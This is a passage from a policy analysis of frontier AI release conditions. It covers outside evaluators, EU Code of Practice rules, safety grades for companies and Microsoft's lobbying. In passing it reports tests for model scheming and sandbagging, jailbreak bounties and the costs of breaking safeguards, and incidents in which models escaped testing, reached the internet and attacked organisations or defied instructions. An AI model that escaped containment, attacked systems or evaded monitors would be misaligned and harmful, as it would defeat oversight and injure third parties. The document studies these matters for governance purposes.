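Payment is another concern. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. It reported no financial ties to METR or to the British and American government institutes. Google DeepMind also pays its testers and checks them for conflicts of interest. The index's reviewers thought that being paid by developers makes assessors less independent. That concern is reasonable, but someone has to pay for skilled work, and companies in other industries pay their own auditors. The greater danger is that the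 developer chooses the evaluator and can replace it next time.

Control over publication may matter more than the fee. OpenAI's evaluators can publish freely about a released model if they test it independently, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before release. An evaluator who found a serious problem before launch could warn the company, but would need its permission to warn the public. OpenAI also has the final say on what its system card contains.

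### What outsiders found in GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7

GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship in spring 2026, had an unusually large group of outside testers. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, looked for scheming, sabotage and deliberate underperformance. SecureBio and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's biological abilities. The US centre also tested its hacking abilities, as did the UK AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular. METR had early access but did not evaluate the model, because it was short of capacity and already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

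Apollo found no evidence that the version of GPT-5.5 it tested posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe through scheming than the comparison models. This agrees with OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than earlier models but not in any severe way. However, Apollo's finding is reassuring only if the comparison models posed an acceptable risk, which it does not establish.

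OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for hacking, but below Critical, because the model could not build complete working attacks on well-defended real targets by itself. The British institute tested the model on simulated networks with a limit of 50 or 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Such limits keep costs down, but an attacker with more money could run the model for longer.

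The British institute also tested OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI gave it prototypes, the design of the monitoring system, the policy on biological content, and the monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI says this made the stress tests more rigorous and weaknesses easier to find. Attackers would rarely know so much, so safeguards that withstand this kind of test deserve more confidence than those that withstand attacks made without this information.

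A good outside test may not correspond to any condition in a company's framework. The British institute tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a person more than ten hours. The model completed the equivalent of about five hours of human work. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no capability threshold for hacking, so no result could have triggered a requirement under it.

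Developers also pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biological test questions, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Both companies require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, so the public learns little about how often the attacks succeed.

Independent attacks on released models are easier to compare than companies' own descriptions of their safeguards, since every company could call its safeguards adequate. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while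 those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

### Who can delay a release

The terms that companies described to the Future of Life Institute give evaluators no power to delay a release. An evaluator can report a danger, but the company decides what to do about it. The British institute has no legal power to block a release either. Outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished after many OpenAI staff were already using the model, so they came too late to influence the decision to give those staff access.

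The US government has more influence. In summer 2026, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier restricted two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities.

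A government test that can delay a launch gives evaluators some of the power they otherwise lack. But the White House has decided not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Keeping the questions in a weapons test secret is sensible, but secrecy about the standard for passing is harder to defend, since outsiders cannot tell whether officials lifted restrictions on a model because it passed or because its developer lobbied well.

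### The European rule on external evaluators

Companies that sign the European Code of Practice must test their models for systemic risk and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. The evaluators need technical expertise and must protect confidential information. The company must give them enough access, information, time and resources. The Code's examples of access include the model version with the fewest safeguards, the model's reasoning, and its activations, which are the internal signals it produces while working. None of the companies that answered the institute's question about access reported letting testers see activations.

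Signatories also may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without permission. Otherwise a company could learn the test questions and train its next model to do well on them. OpenAI deletes this data on request where technically possible, and Google DeepMind says it does not log it.

A company does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it cannot find qualified ones despite reasonable efforts, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

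The company decides separately for each risk whether it can skip the outside test. Say it has already released a model after the Code's full process and now wants to release a cheaper version. To skip the outside test for cyber offence, it has to show that the new model creates no materially different ways to cause harm, scores no higher than the old one on suitable quick tests, and has no known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk.

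This exception saves scarce expert time on minor updates, and without it companies might commission superficial reviews of every small change. But a reference model can qualify if it was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025, so it may never have had an independent evaluation. Equal scores are also weak evidence of equal risk once a test has become too easy. Anthropic acknowledges that the latest models score near the maximum on almost all capture-the-flag hacking tests, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Two models could both score 96 per cent even though one is far more dangerous. The condition about known differences may catch such a case, but the company itself judges whether its model meets that condition.

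The rule on external assessment changed several times during drafting. The first draft called for independent experts to assess models and safeguards throughout a model's life, as appropriate. By the third draft, signatories had to obtain an external assessment of systemic risk before release unless the model counted as sufficiently safe. Industry groups objected that the AI Act does not require this. The Act's preamble gives them some support, because it mentions "internal or independent external testing", which seems to leave the choice open. But the Act does require state-of-the-art evaluation, and a company that stands to profit from a release is poorly placed to be the only judge of its own tests.

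The final Code keeps the duty but narrows it from external risk assessment to external model evaluation. An external risk assessor might have examined the company's whole argument, including its estimate of residual risk, whereas an evaluator only has to test the model. Those tests can show that the model crossed a threshold or that its safeguards failed. The Code doesn't require anyone outside the company to check before release whether the acceptance criterion was reasonable or whether the company followed it.

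### Grading the companies

Scorecards let readers compare companies without access to their models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent a survey to all nine companies, five of which returned it. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

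| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

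The framework grade is the most relevant to conditions for release. It covers how a company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, treats them and assigns responsibility. The overall grade also covers many other topics, including military work, user privacy and whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's political views.

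Reviewers criticised all the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic still got the best framework grade. The criticism and the grade are consistent if the grade rewards detailed thresholds and procedures, but a reader who sees only the grade would not learn of the retreat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly that the companies' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

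The index reflects what companies publish better than what they do. The institute admits that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Mistral, for example, got an F partly because it has not published a framework, but it has signed the European Code, under which companies send their frameworks to the AI Office. The public cannot tell whether Mistral has a good unpublished framework.

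Companies also told the institute how far they had implemented their own frameworks. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially done so, and OpenAI said the work was in progress. OpenAI may have claimed the least only because it was the most candid. Google DeepMind's answer is the hardest to check, since the reviewers found that the company has no internal or external audit of its framework.

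### Making frameworks easier to check

The index's reviewers want OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk. They also want Google DeepMind and Meta to have their frameworks audited. They recommend that OpenAI stop letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, and that it promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring such a notice, even for a model too dangerous to release.

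FAR.AI proposes a common minimum for safeguards, made up only of defences that some developers already use on their own products. This would give outsiders a list to check, and a company could hardly object that the minimum is technically impossible to meet. Meeting it would not show that the risk is acceptable, because even the best current defences may be too weak for a more capable model.

A framework could also make the result of an outside test part of a release condition. For example, a company might promise to release a model with High biological capability only if an independent team, given a stated budget and number of weeks, fails to find a universal jailbreak. Anyone who saw the team's report would know whether the company had met the condition. The risk is that the company would train its safeguards against that one test. It could reduce this risk by publishing the pass mark and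 letting the evaluators choose the attacks.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator has to talk to a company's staff to learn how it reached a decision. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

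Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave a different kind of reason, the way Korbak communicated with METR, but no further details. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face accident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

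OpenAI denies this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The two accounts are partly compatible, since Korbak could have been doing an assigned job and still have shared something OpenAI's rules kept inside the company. OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was, so outsiders cannot tell whether it enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being frank.

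Whoever is right, some employees will probably say less to the next evaluator, because they know that colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with one. In their letter, the three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow independent safety monitors inside the company. Those monitors will learn much less if staff refer every question to a lawyer.

California's SB 53 bans retaliation against staff for some reports, but not for reports to a private evaluator, even one the company invited. Companies could fill this gap by agreeing in writing what staff may share with an evaluator and letting the evaluator publish the agreement.

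### The Commission's powers and the first investigations

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models without an invitation, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

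The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or refusing access, so it is the only outsider that can require a company to show how it made a release decision.

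Political pressure may limit how the EU uses its enforcement powers. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews (2026) that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

The first cases concern testing rather than release. They involve the break-in at Hugging Face and a similar incident at Anthropic, which disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, asking among other things whether the breaches had affected anyone based in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would say only that it had requested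 information and was "currently assessing the replies". Neither company has yet been found to have broken the Act.

It is uncertain whether the Commission has a case. Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers doubt it does. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. On this reading, an accident during a test falls outside the AI Office's authority, although other laws, such as those against hacking, may still apply.

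The opposing argument rests on the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use, and the word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act also does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". The agents did reach real systems, but the companies had not intended a real-world test, which weakens the argument that this provision applies.

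The reading based on Article 55 seems closer to the Act's purpose, since a model can cause large-scale harm without going on sale. But the exemption is broad and plainly worded, so a court might well side with the companies. The timing of each incident could also matter, because the exemption ends once a company puts the model on the market.

The outcome will affect release conditions that apply during development. If the exemption covers everything before a model goes on the market, the Commission could not fine a signatory of the Code for continuing to develop an unreleased model with unacceptable risks.

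## Whether the conditions repeat the risk assessment

Under the European Code, a company has to assess a model's risks, usually with the help of outside testers, and report the results to the AI Office. During drafting, some in the industry argued that a separate release condition would add nothing to these duties. In its response to the first draft, ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, wrote that listing "Conditions for proceeding" had "no purpose" because other parts of the Code, such as the rules on risk assessment, would already cover them.

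ACT made the same objection to the conditions for not proceeding, because a failed risk assessment would already be a reason to stop. It added that a company cannot list all its reasons for a decision unless it can predict the future. ACT agreed that frameworks describing how a company makes release decisions are generally helpful, but still asked the drafters to delete the whole measure.

The argument about prediction is weak, because a company can promise to withhold any model that meets a stated condition and still withhold other models for reasons nobody foresaw.

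ACT's main argument is better, but it assumes that the two decisions that make up a release condition have already been made. A model can fail a risk assessment only if someone has decided what level of risk counts as failure, and the failure stops a release only if the company has committed to act on it.

### Microsoft's complaint about overlapping rules

In two papers, Microsoft made a broader complaint about repetition. Its German subsidiary sent them to the economy ministry in Berlin, according to *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbyists.

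In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, sent on 10 February 2025, Microsoft called many of the rules for models with systemic risk too prescriptive or "duplicative". Its clearest example of repetition was a report every six months on whether a company was following its framework and whether the framework was adequate. Microsoft feared that safety engineers would spend their time on "redundant documentation" and wanted companies to update their model reports only after a major change in a model's risks. The paper does not mention release conditions.

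Microsoft sent *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* on 8 April. In it, the company described the commitments as "lengthy, overlapping, and convoluted" and named nine of the draft's 16 safety commitments as examples. It said that five of them dealt with assessing and mitigating risks, and that four more added expectations about assessments for deployment decisions:

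| Commitment | Subject | Microsoft's grouping | Change Microsoft suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| II.2 | Assessment and safeguards throughout a model's life | Assessing and mitigating risks | Merge with II.4, II.6 and II.7 |
| II.4 | Analysis of each risk | Assessing and mitigating risks | Merge with II.2, II.6 and II.7 |
| II.6 | Safety safeguards | Assessing and mitigating risks | Merge with II.2, II.4 and II.7 |
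| II.7 | Security safeguards | Assessing and mitigating risks | Merge with II.2, II.4 and II.6 |
| II.11 | Outside assessment | Assessing and mitigating risks | Make it optional |
| II.1 | Framework | Assessments for deployment decisions | Add suitable parts of II.9.2 |
| II.5 | Deciding whether a risk is acceptable | Assessments for deployment decisions | None |
| II.8 | Model report | Assessments for deployment decisions | Add suitable parts of II.9.2 |
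| II.9 | Adequacy assessments | Assessments for deployment decisions | Delete II.9.2 |

Microsoft offered the merger only as an example, so it may have had others in mind. But it did not propose merging or deleting II.5, which contained the release condition.

The complaint was partly fair. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required companies to consider how well their safeguards worked as part of the risk analysis in II.4, and to assess and mitigate risks throughout development under II.2. II.6 and II.7 covered the safeguards themselves. A company that wanted to know when to test a new filter would have had to read several commitments together.

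Microsoft objected most strongly to Measure II.9.2, which required an early assessment of each model. Four weeks after telling the Commission about a model, a company would have had to submit forecasts of its capabilities, a list of possible systemic risks, and its plans for assessing and mitigating them. Microsoft pointed out that training would usually be unfinished by then, so the assessment would be premature and misleading. It thought a company's promise to follow its framework during development, together with the later model report, should be enough.

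Microsoft was right that such an early assessment could not show how dangerous the finished model would be. But officials could have used the early plan to check whether the company later ran the tests it had planned. The measure also covered risks that arise during development, and the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during testing, before the AI Office would have received a report made at release.

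Other trade groups found the third draft's reporting duties too cumbersome. In an open letter quoted in Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve digital associations called the draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction". Hugging Face, by contrast, listed avoiding duplication among the draft's improvements.

According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology companies of lobbying the Commission to water down the Code. Microsoft had an interest in lighter duties, but that does not make its examples of repetition wrong.

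### What the final Code cut

In the final Code, the drafters reduced the 16 safety commitments to ten and dropped the separate commitment on adequacy assessments. Instead, as Samwald and colleagues set out, companies review their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe that a framework is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. This largely answers Microsoft's objection to six-monthly reviews.

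The drafters also let a company refer to information it has already given the AI Office instead of repeating it. It may also cover several models in one report if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others.

But the drafters kept the release condition and made the decision on acceptable risk a separate commitment. They also kept risk analysis separate from safeguards and still required outside testing in most cases. They therefore seem to have agreed that the Code was too repetitive, but not that the release condition was part of the repetition.

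Trade groups noticed the cuts but still wanted more. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, the Computer & Communications Industry Association acknowledged that the safety measures were more streamlined but found the Code too prescriptive overall. Bitkom (2025), the German digital association, said the Code was simpler but called its assessment duties very extensive and vaguely worded. BSA (2025), a software industry group, welcomed the Code's greater flexibility and closer fit with the AI Act.

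These reactions are not fully independent of Microsoft's, because BSA represents Microsoft and Microsoft is a member of Bitkom. Microsoft helps write the position papers of associations it belongs to, according to the Lobbyregister's *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2025). Despite its own objections, Microsoft had signed the Code by 31 July 2025, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

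### One test result, two decisions

An invented example shows what a release condition adds to an assessment. A company recruits 200 people with basic technical training and gives them a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. Half of them are allowed to use the company's new model. In that group 32 people succeed, compared with 20 in the other group, so the model's measured uplift is 32 ÷ 20 = 1.6.

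The company has promised to release the model only if the uplift is no higher than 2.0. Since the uplift is 1.6, the company releases the model.

Suppose the company's condition also includes a safety margin. Because a trial may understate what determined attackers could achieve, the company multiplies the result by 1.3 before comparing it with the limit. This gives 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08, which is above the limit of 2.0, so the company holds the model back.

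Both cases have the same trial and measured uplift, but the decisions are opposite. The company may release the model when m × u ≤ L, where u is the measured uplift, m is the margin and L is the limit. The assessment provides only u, so the condition has to set m and L, which can't be worked out from the trial.

A more thorough assessment would not remove the need for the conditions. In a trial with 100 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 1.0 to 2.6. The model may hardly help at all, or it may help far more than the limit allows. A larger trial would narrow this range, but the company would still have to decide whether to compare the limit with the middle of the range or the top.

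ACT could reply that the limit and the margin belong in the risk assessment, so a separate list of conditions is unnecessary. Google DeepMind's framework works roughly like this, with the release decision as the last step of the assessment. That is a reasonable way to organise the rules, but the assessment would then have to include the limit and the company's promise to respect it. Without them, the company would be free to release the model at any level of uplift.

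### Using the same evidence twice

In the example, the company uses the same trial to estimate the risk and to make its decision. This is the most obvious overlap between assessments and conditions, and it adds almost no work because the company runs the trial only once. OpenAI likewise used Astra's hacking results both to rate the model Critical and to decide which safeguards it needed.

None of the main frameworks requires a company to run a second trial just for the release decision, which would be wasteful. The Code expressly lets companies rely on earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

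Having someone else repeat a risk assessment can reveal mistakes in the original. METR found Anthropic's staff survey inadequate as evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, and relied partly on its own tests to conclude that the risk was very low. If companies had treated METR's work as a duplicate of Anthropic's, nobody outside them would have had a good reason to believe that conclusion.

Using evidence twice can also distort a decision if staff apply the safety margin each time. Suppose the limit in the example were 2.5. With the margin applied once, the result of 2.08 would allow the release. But if the testers applied the margin before passing on their result and the executives applied it again, the figure would be 1.6 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.70, and the company would withhold a model that met its own condition.

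Companies could easily count the same uncertainty twice, because they build margins into different steps. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it scores some of its biology tests, while Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below its critical levels. The Code reduces the danger by requiring the model report to include details of the safety margin, so that readers can check for double counting.

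### Stating the same criterion twice

The Code mentions the acceptance criterion in its rules on both the framework and acceptable risk. This repetition is harmless, because Samwald and colleagues link the two passages and the company writes the criterion only once, in its framework. The drafters removed similar repetition when they merged two commitments in the third draft, and the condition still became firmer in the final Code.

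The repetition is more serious when a company states its criteria in two documents, because the two versions can differ. For example, OpenAI's two frameworks set different thresholds for severe harm, so OpenAI might treat a danger as severe under one but not the other. The difference may be deliberate, since the documents serve different purposes, but a reader who knows only one could misunderstand what OpenAI has promised.

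One solution is to put every criterion in a single document and refer to it elsewhere. METR (2025) has published a sample framework that combines the Code's requirements with elements common in voluntary frameworks, and marks the parts that come from the Code or the AI Act. A company using this format could still promise more than the law requires, and readers could see which promises were voluntary. But it might hesitate to make extra promises in California, where SB 53 could make those binding too.

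### Filing the same result in several documents

The strongest case for the complaint is the number of documents. Suppose the company in the example has signed the Code and also sells its model in California and New York. Like Anthropic, it has a voluntary policy and publishes Risk Reports. Once New York's law takes effect in January 2027, the company would probably report its trial and its decision as follows:

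| Document | Main readers | Trial result | Limit and margin | Reasons for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for the Code and state laws | AI Office, state officials, the public | No | Yes | No |
| Voluntary policy | The public | No | Yes | No |
| Model report under the Code | AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System card, which also serves as the release report for both states | The public | Summary | Optional | Optional |
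| Risk Report | The public | Yes | Optional | Yes |
| Summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Summary | Optional | Optional |

The trial result would appear in four documents and the limit in at least three. Whenever staff corrected either number, they would have to update every copy. At a small company with a single safety team, that could take noticeable time away from testing.

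Even without the release condition, the company would have to produce all of these documents, including the test results it gives the AI Office and the framework it gives California. It could leave out only the passages that set the limit and explain the decision.

Those passages are a small part of the Code's model report. Samwald and colleagues' requirements for documenting the assessment and safeguards are much longer. The company must provide all relevant test results, explain how it ran and scored each test, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Regulators would reduce paperwork far more by simplifying these requirements.

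They could also let one document serve several readers. An early version of the Code required this by making companies send the AI Office their internal version of the report, but a later version dropped the rule. ACT had asked for the deletion, arguing that a company should never have to give an enforcement authority information about its internal decisions. ACT had a legitimate interest in confidentiality, but it preferred that companies write additional documents rather than disclose more.

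Some repetition is useful because readers need different information. The AI Office has to see details of a weapons test that would be dangerous to publish, while customers may need only a short summary. A company could meet both needs with one full report and a redacted version, if officials in each jurisdiction accepted the same format.

### Owing the same duty under several laws

Microsoft also complained in its April paper about overlap within the AI Act. The Act has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, which are the products that companies build with models. Microsoft argued that the Code made model developers assess and monitor uses that the rules for systems already cover. It wanted to remove harmful manipulation from the list of risks that every signatory must assess, partly because the Act already bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques.

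The ban and the assessment concern the same danger but require different things from different companies. If a developer sells access to its model to 1,000 firms, the ban applies to each firm's product. The developer is well placed to find out before release whether the model could manipulate people on a large scale, and those firms are not, so the developer's assessment does not duplicate the firms' duties.

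Microsoft argued more convincingly that manipulation depends heavily on how a product works, so it is difficult to measure in a model alone. A chatbot that remembers its users' worries may be more persuasive than the same model in a translation tool. But this is a reason to test the model in realistic products, which Microsoft did not want the Code to require. Under the final Code, harmful manipulation stays on the list and developers should consider foreseeable products when they assess a model. If a developer sells such products itself, it must also monitor the model in them, though one monitoring system could meet both sets of rules.

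Overlap between jurisdictions is easier to reduce, because much of the evidence is the same and one system card can already serve both California and New York. The release conditions differ more than the evidence does. For release, California requires only that a company describe how it reviews its assessments before deployment, and a company that has justified an acceptance criterion under the Code has already done most of what this takes. But if a company has done only what California requires, it may have no acceptance criterion to show the AI Office.

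### Fixing the limit before the results

The best argument for stating a release condition separately is that a company can do so before it knows the results. In the example, an executive who wants to launch the model will find it awkward to ignore a written limit of 2.0. If the company had set the limit after the trial, the same executive could have proposed 2.1 and given plausible reasons for it.

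Critics can answer that a company can rewrite its own limit. After seeing the figure of 2.08, it could raise the limit to 2.1 or reduce the margin to 1.2, which would lower the figure to 1.92. Developers do change their rules at convenient times, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first applied the standard.

A written limit still helps, because it makes the change visible. Under the Code, a company that updates its framework must include a changelog with the date, the version number, and what it changed and why. The AI Office receives each new version, so an official there could compare the date of the change with the date of the trial.

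The Code's timing rules offer some further protection. A company must confirm its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Microsoft had objected to a similar four-week deadline in Measure II.9.2 because training would usually be unfinished, but that timing is an advantage for an acceptance criterion because the company has to choose the limit before it has tested the finished model.

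This protection works best for a company's first model. For later models, the company already has a framework and can update it at any time, including between the last test and the release. The Code does not prevent a company from applying a new limit to a model it has already tested. Regulators could close this gap by requiring a company to judge each model by the limit that was in force when testing began, unless the new limit is stricter. The company could still correct a bad limit, but a looser one would apply only to later models.

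### Microsoft's call for mandatory testing

Microsoft has since asked for stricter rules in the United States than the ones it opposed in Europe. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published on 8 December, proposes that the government test the most advanced models before release and that the law make this testing mandatory. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said voluntary disclosure requirements were not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

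In April 2025, by contrast, Microsoft wanted outside assessment to remain optional. It argued that there were too few qualified assessors, the science was immature, and a requirement would use up scarce resources without clear benefits. It thought the Code should encourage outside assessment only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. A large company with its own experts would seldom have met the second condition.

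| Question | Microsoft in April 2025 | Microsoft in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must outsiders test a model before release? | No, but the Code could encourage it | Yes, the government should test the most advanced models |
| What about the shortage of testers? | A reason against a requirement | A reason for governments to invest in testing |
| How should companies avoid repeated work? | Merge overlapping rules | Reuse evidence and recognise equivalent assessments |

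The positions conflict less than they appear to. The European rule covers every model with systemic risk unless an exception applies, while the American proposal is for models "at the true frontier", whose risks officials understand least. Government testers may also have secret information about weapons that private assessors lack. There is also newer evidence. In *AI safety can't wait*, the blog post accompanying the paper, Smith (2026) cites AI systems that defied instructions in 2026 and AI-enabled cyberattacks that took down services. Even so, Microsoft has dropped its earlier view that a developer with enough in-house expertise does not need an outside test.

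Microsoft is still concerned about repeated work. It wants governments to agree on compatible tests and standards of evidence, and to recognise each other's assessments where the methods and requirements are equivalent. In the example, the company would run its trial once and several governments could use the result. This would address the most wasteful kind of overlap without requiring governments to agree on how much uplift is tolerable.

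Microsoft also separates the test from the decision. It writes that testing must "inform decisions about what may proceed", and that governments should keep authority over requirements and important decisions. The third draft of the Code used similarly weak wording. But Microsoft would also give officials the power to halt releases of frontier models by mid-2027, according to *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026).

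Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, reports that Smith wants government testing to complement companies' internal controls, not replace them. The same model might then have to meet both a company's condition and a government's. The two conditions would be duplicates only if they used the same limit and the same judge. If only the company in the example applied a margin, it would hold back a model that officials would have allowed, and if only the government applied one, officials could stop a release that the company had approved.
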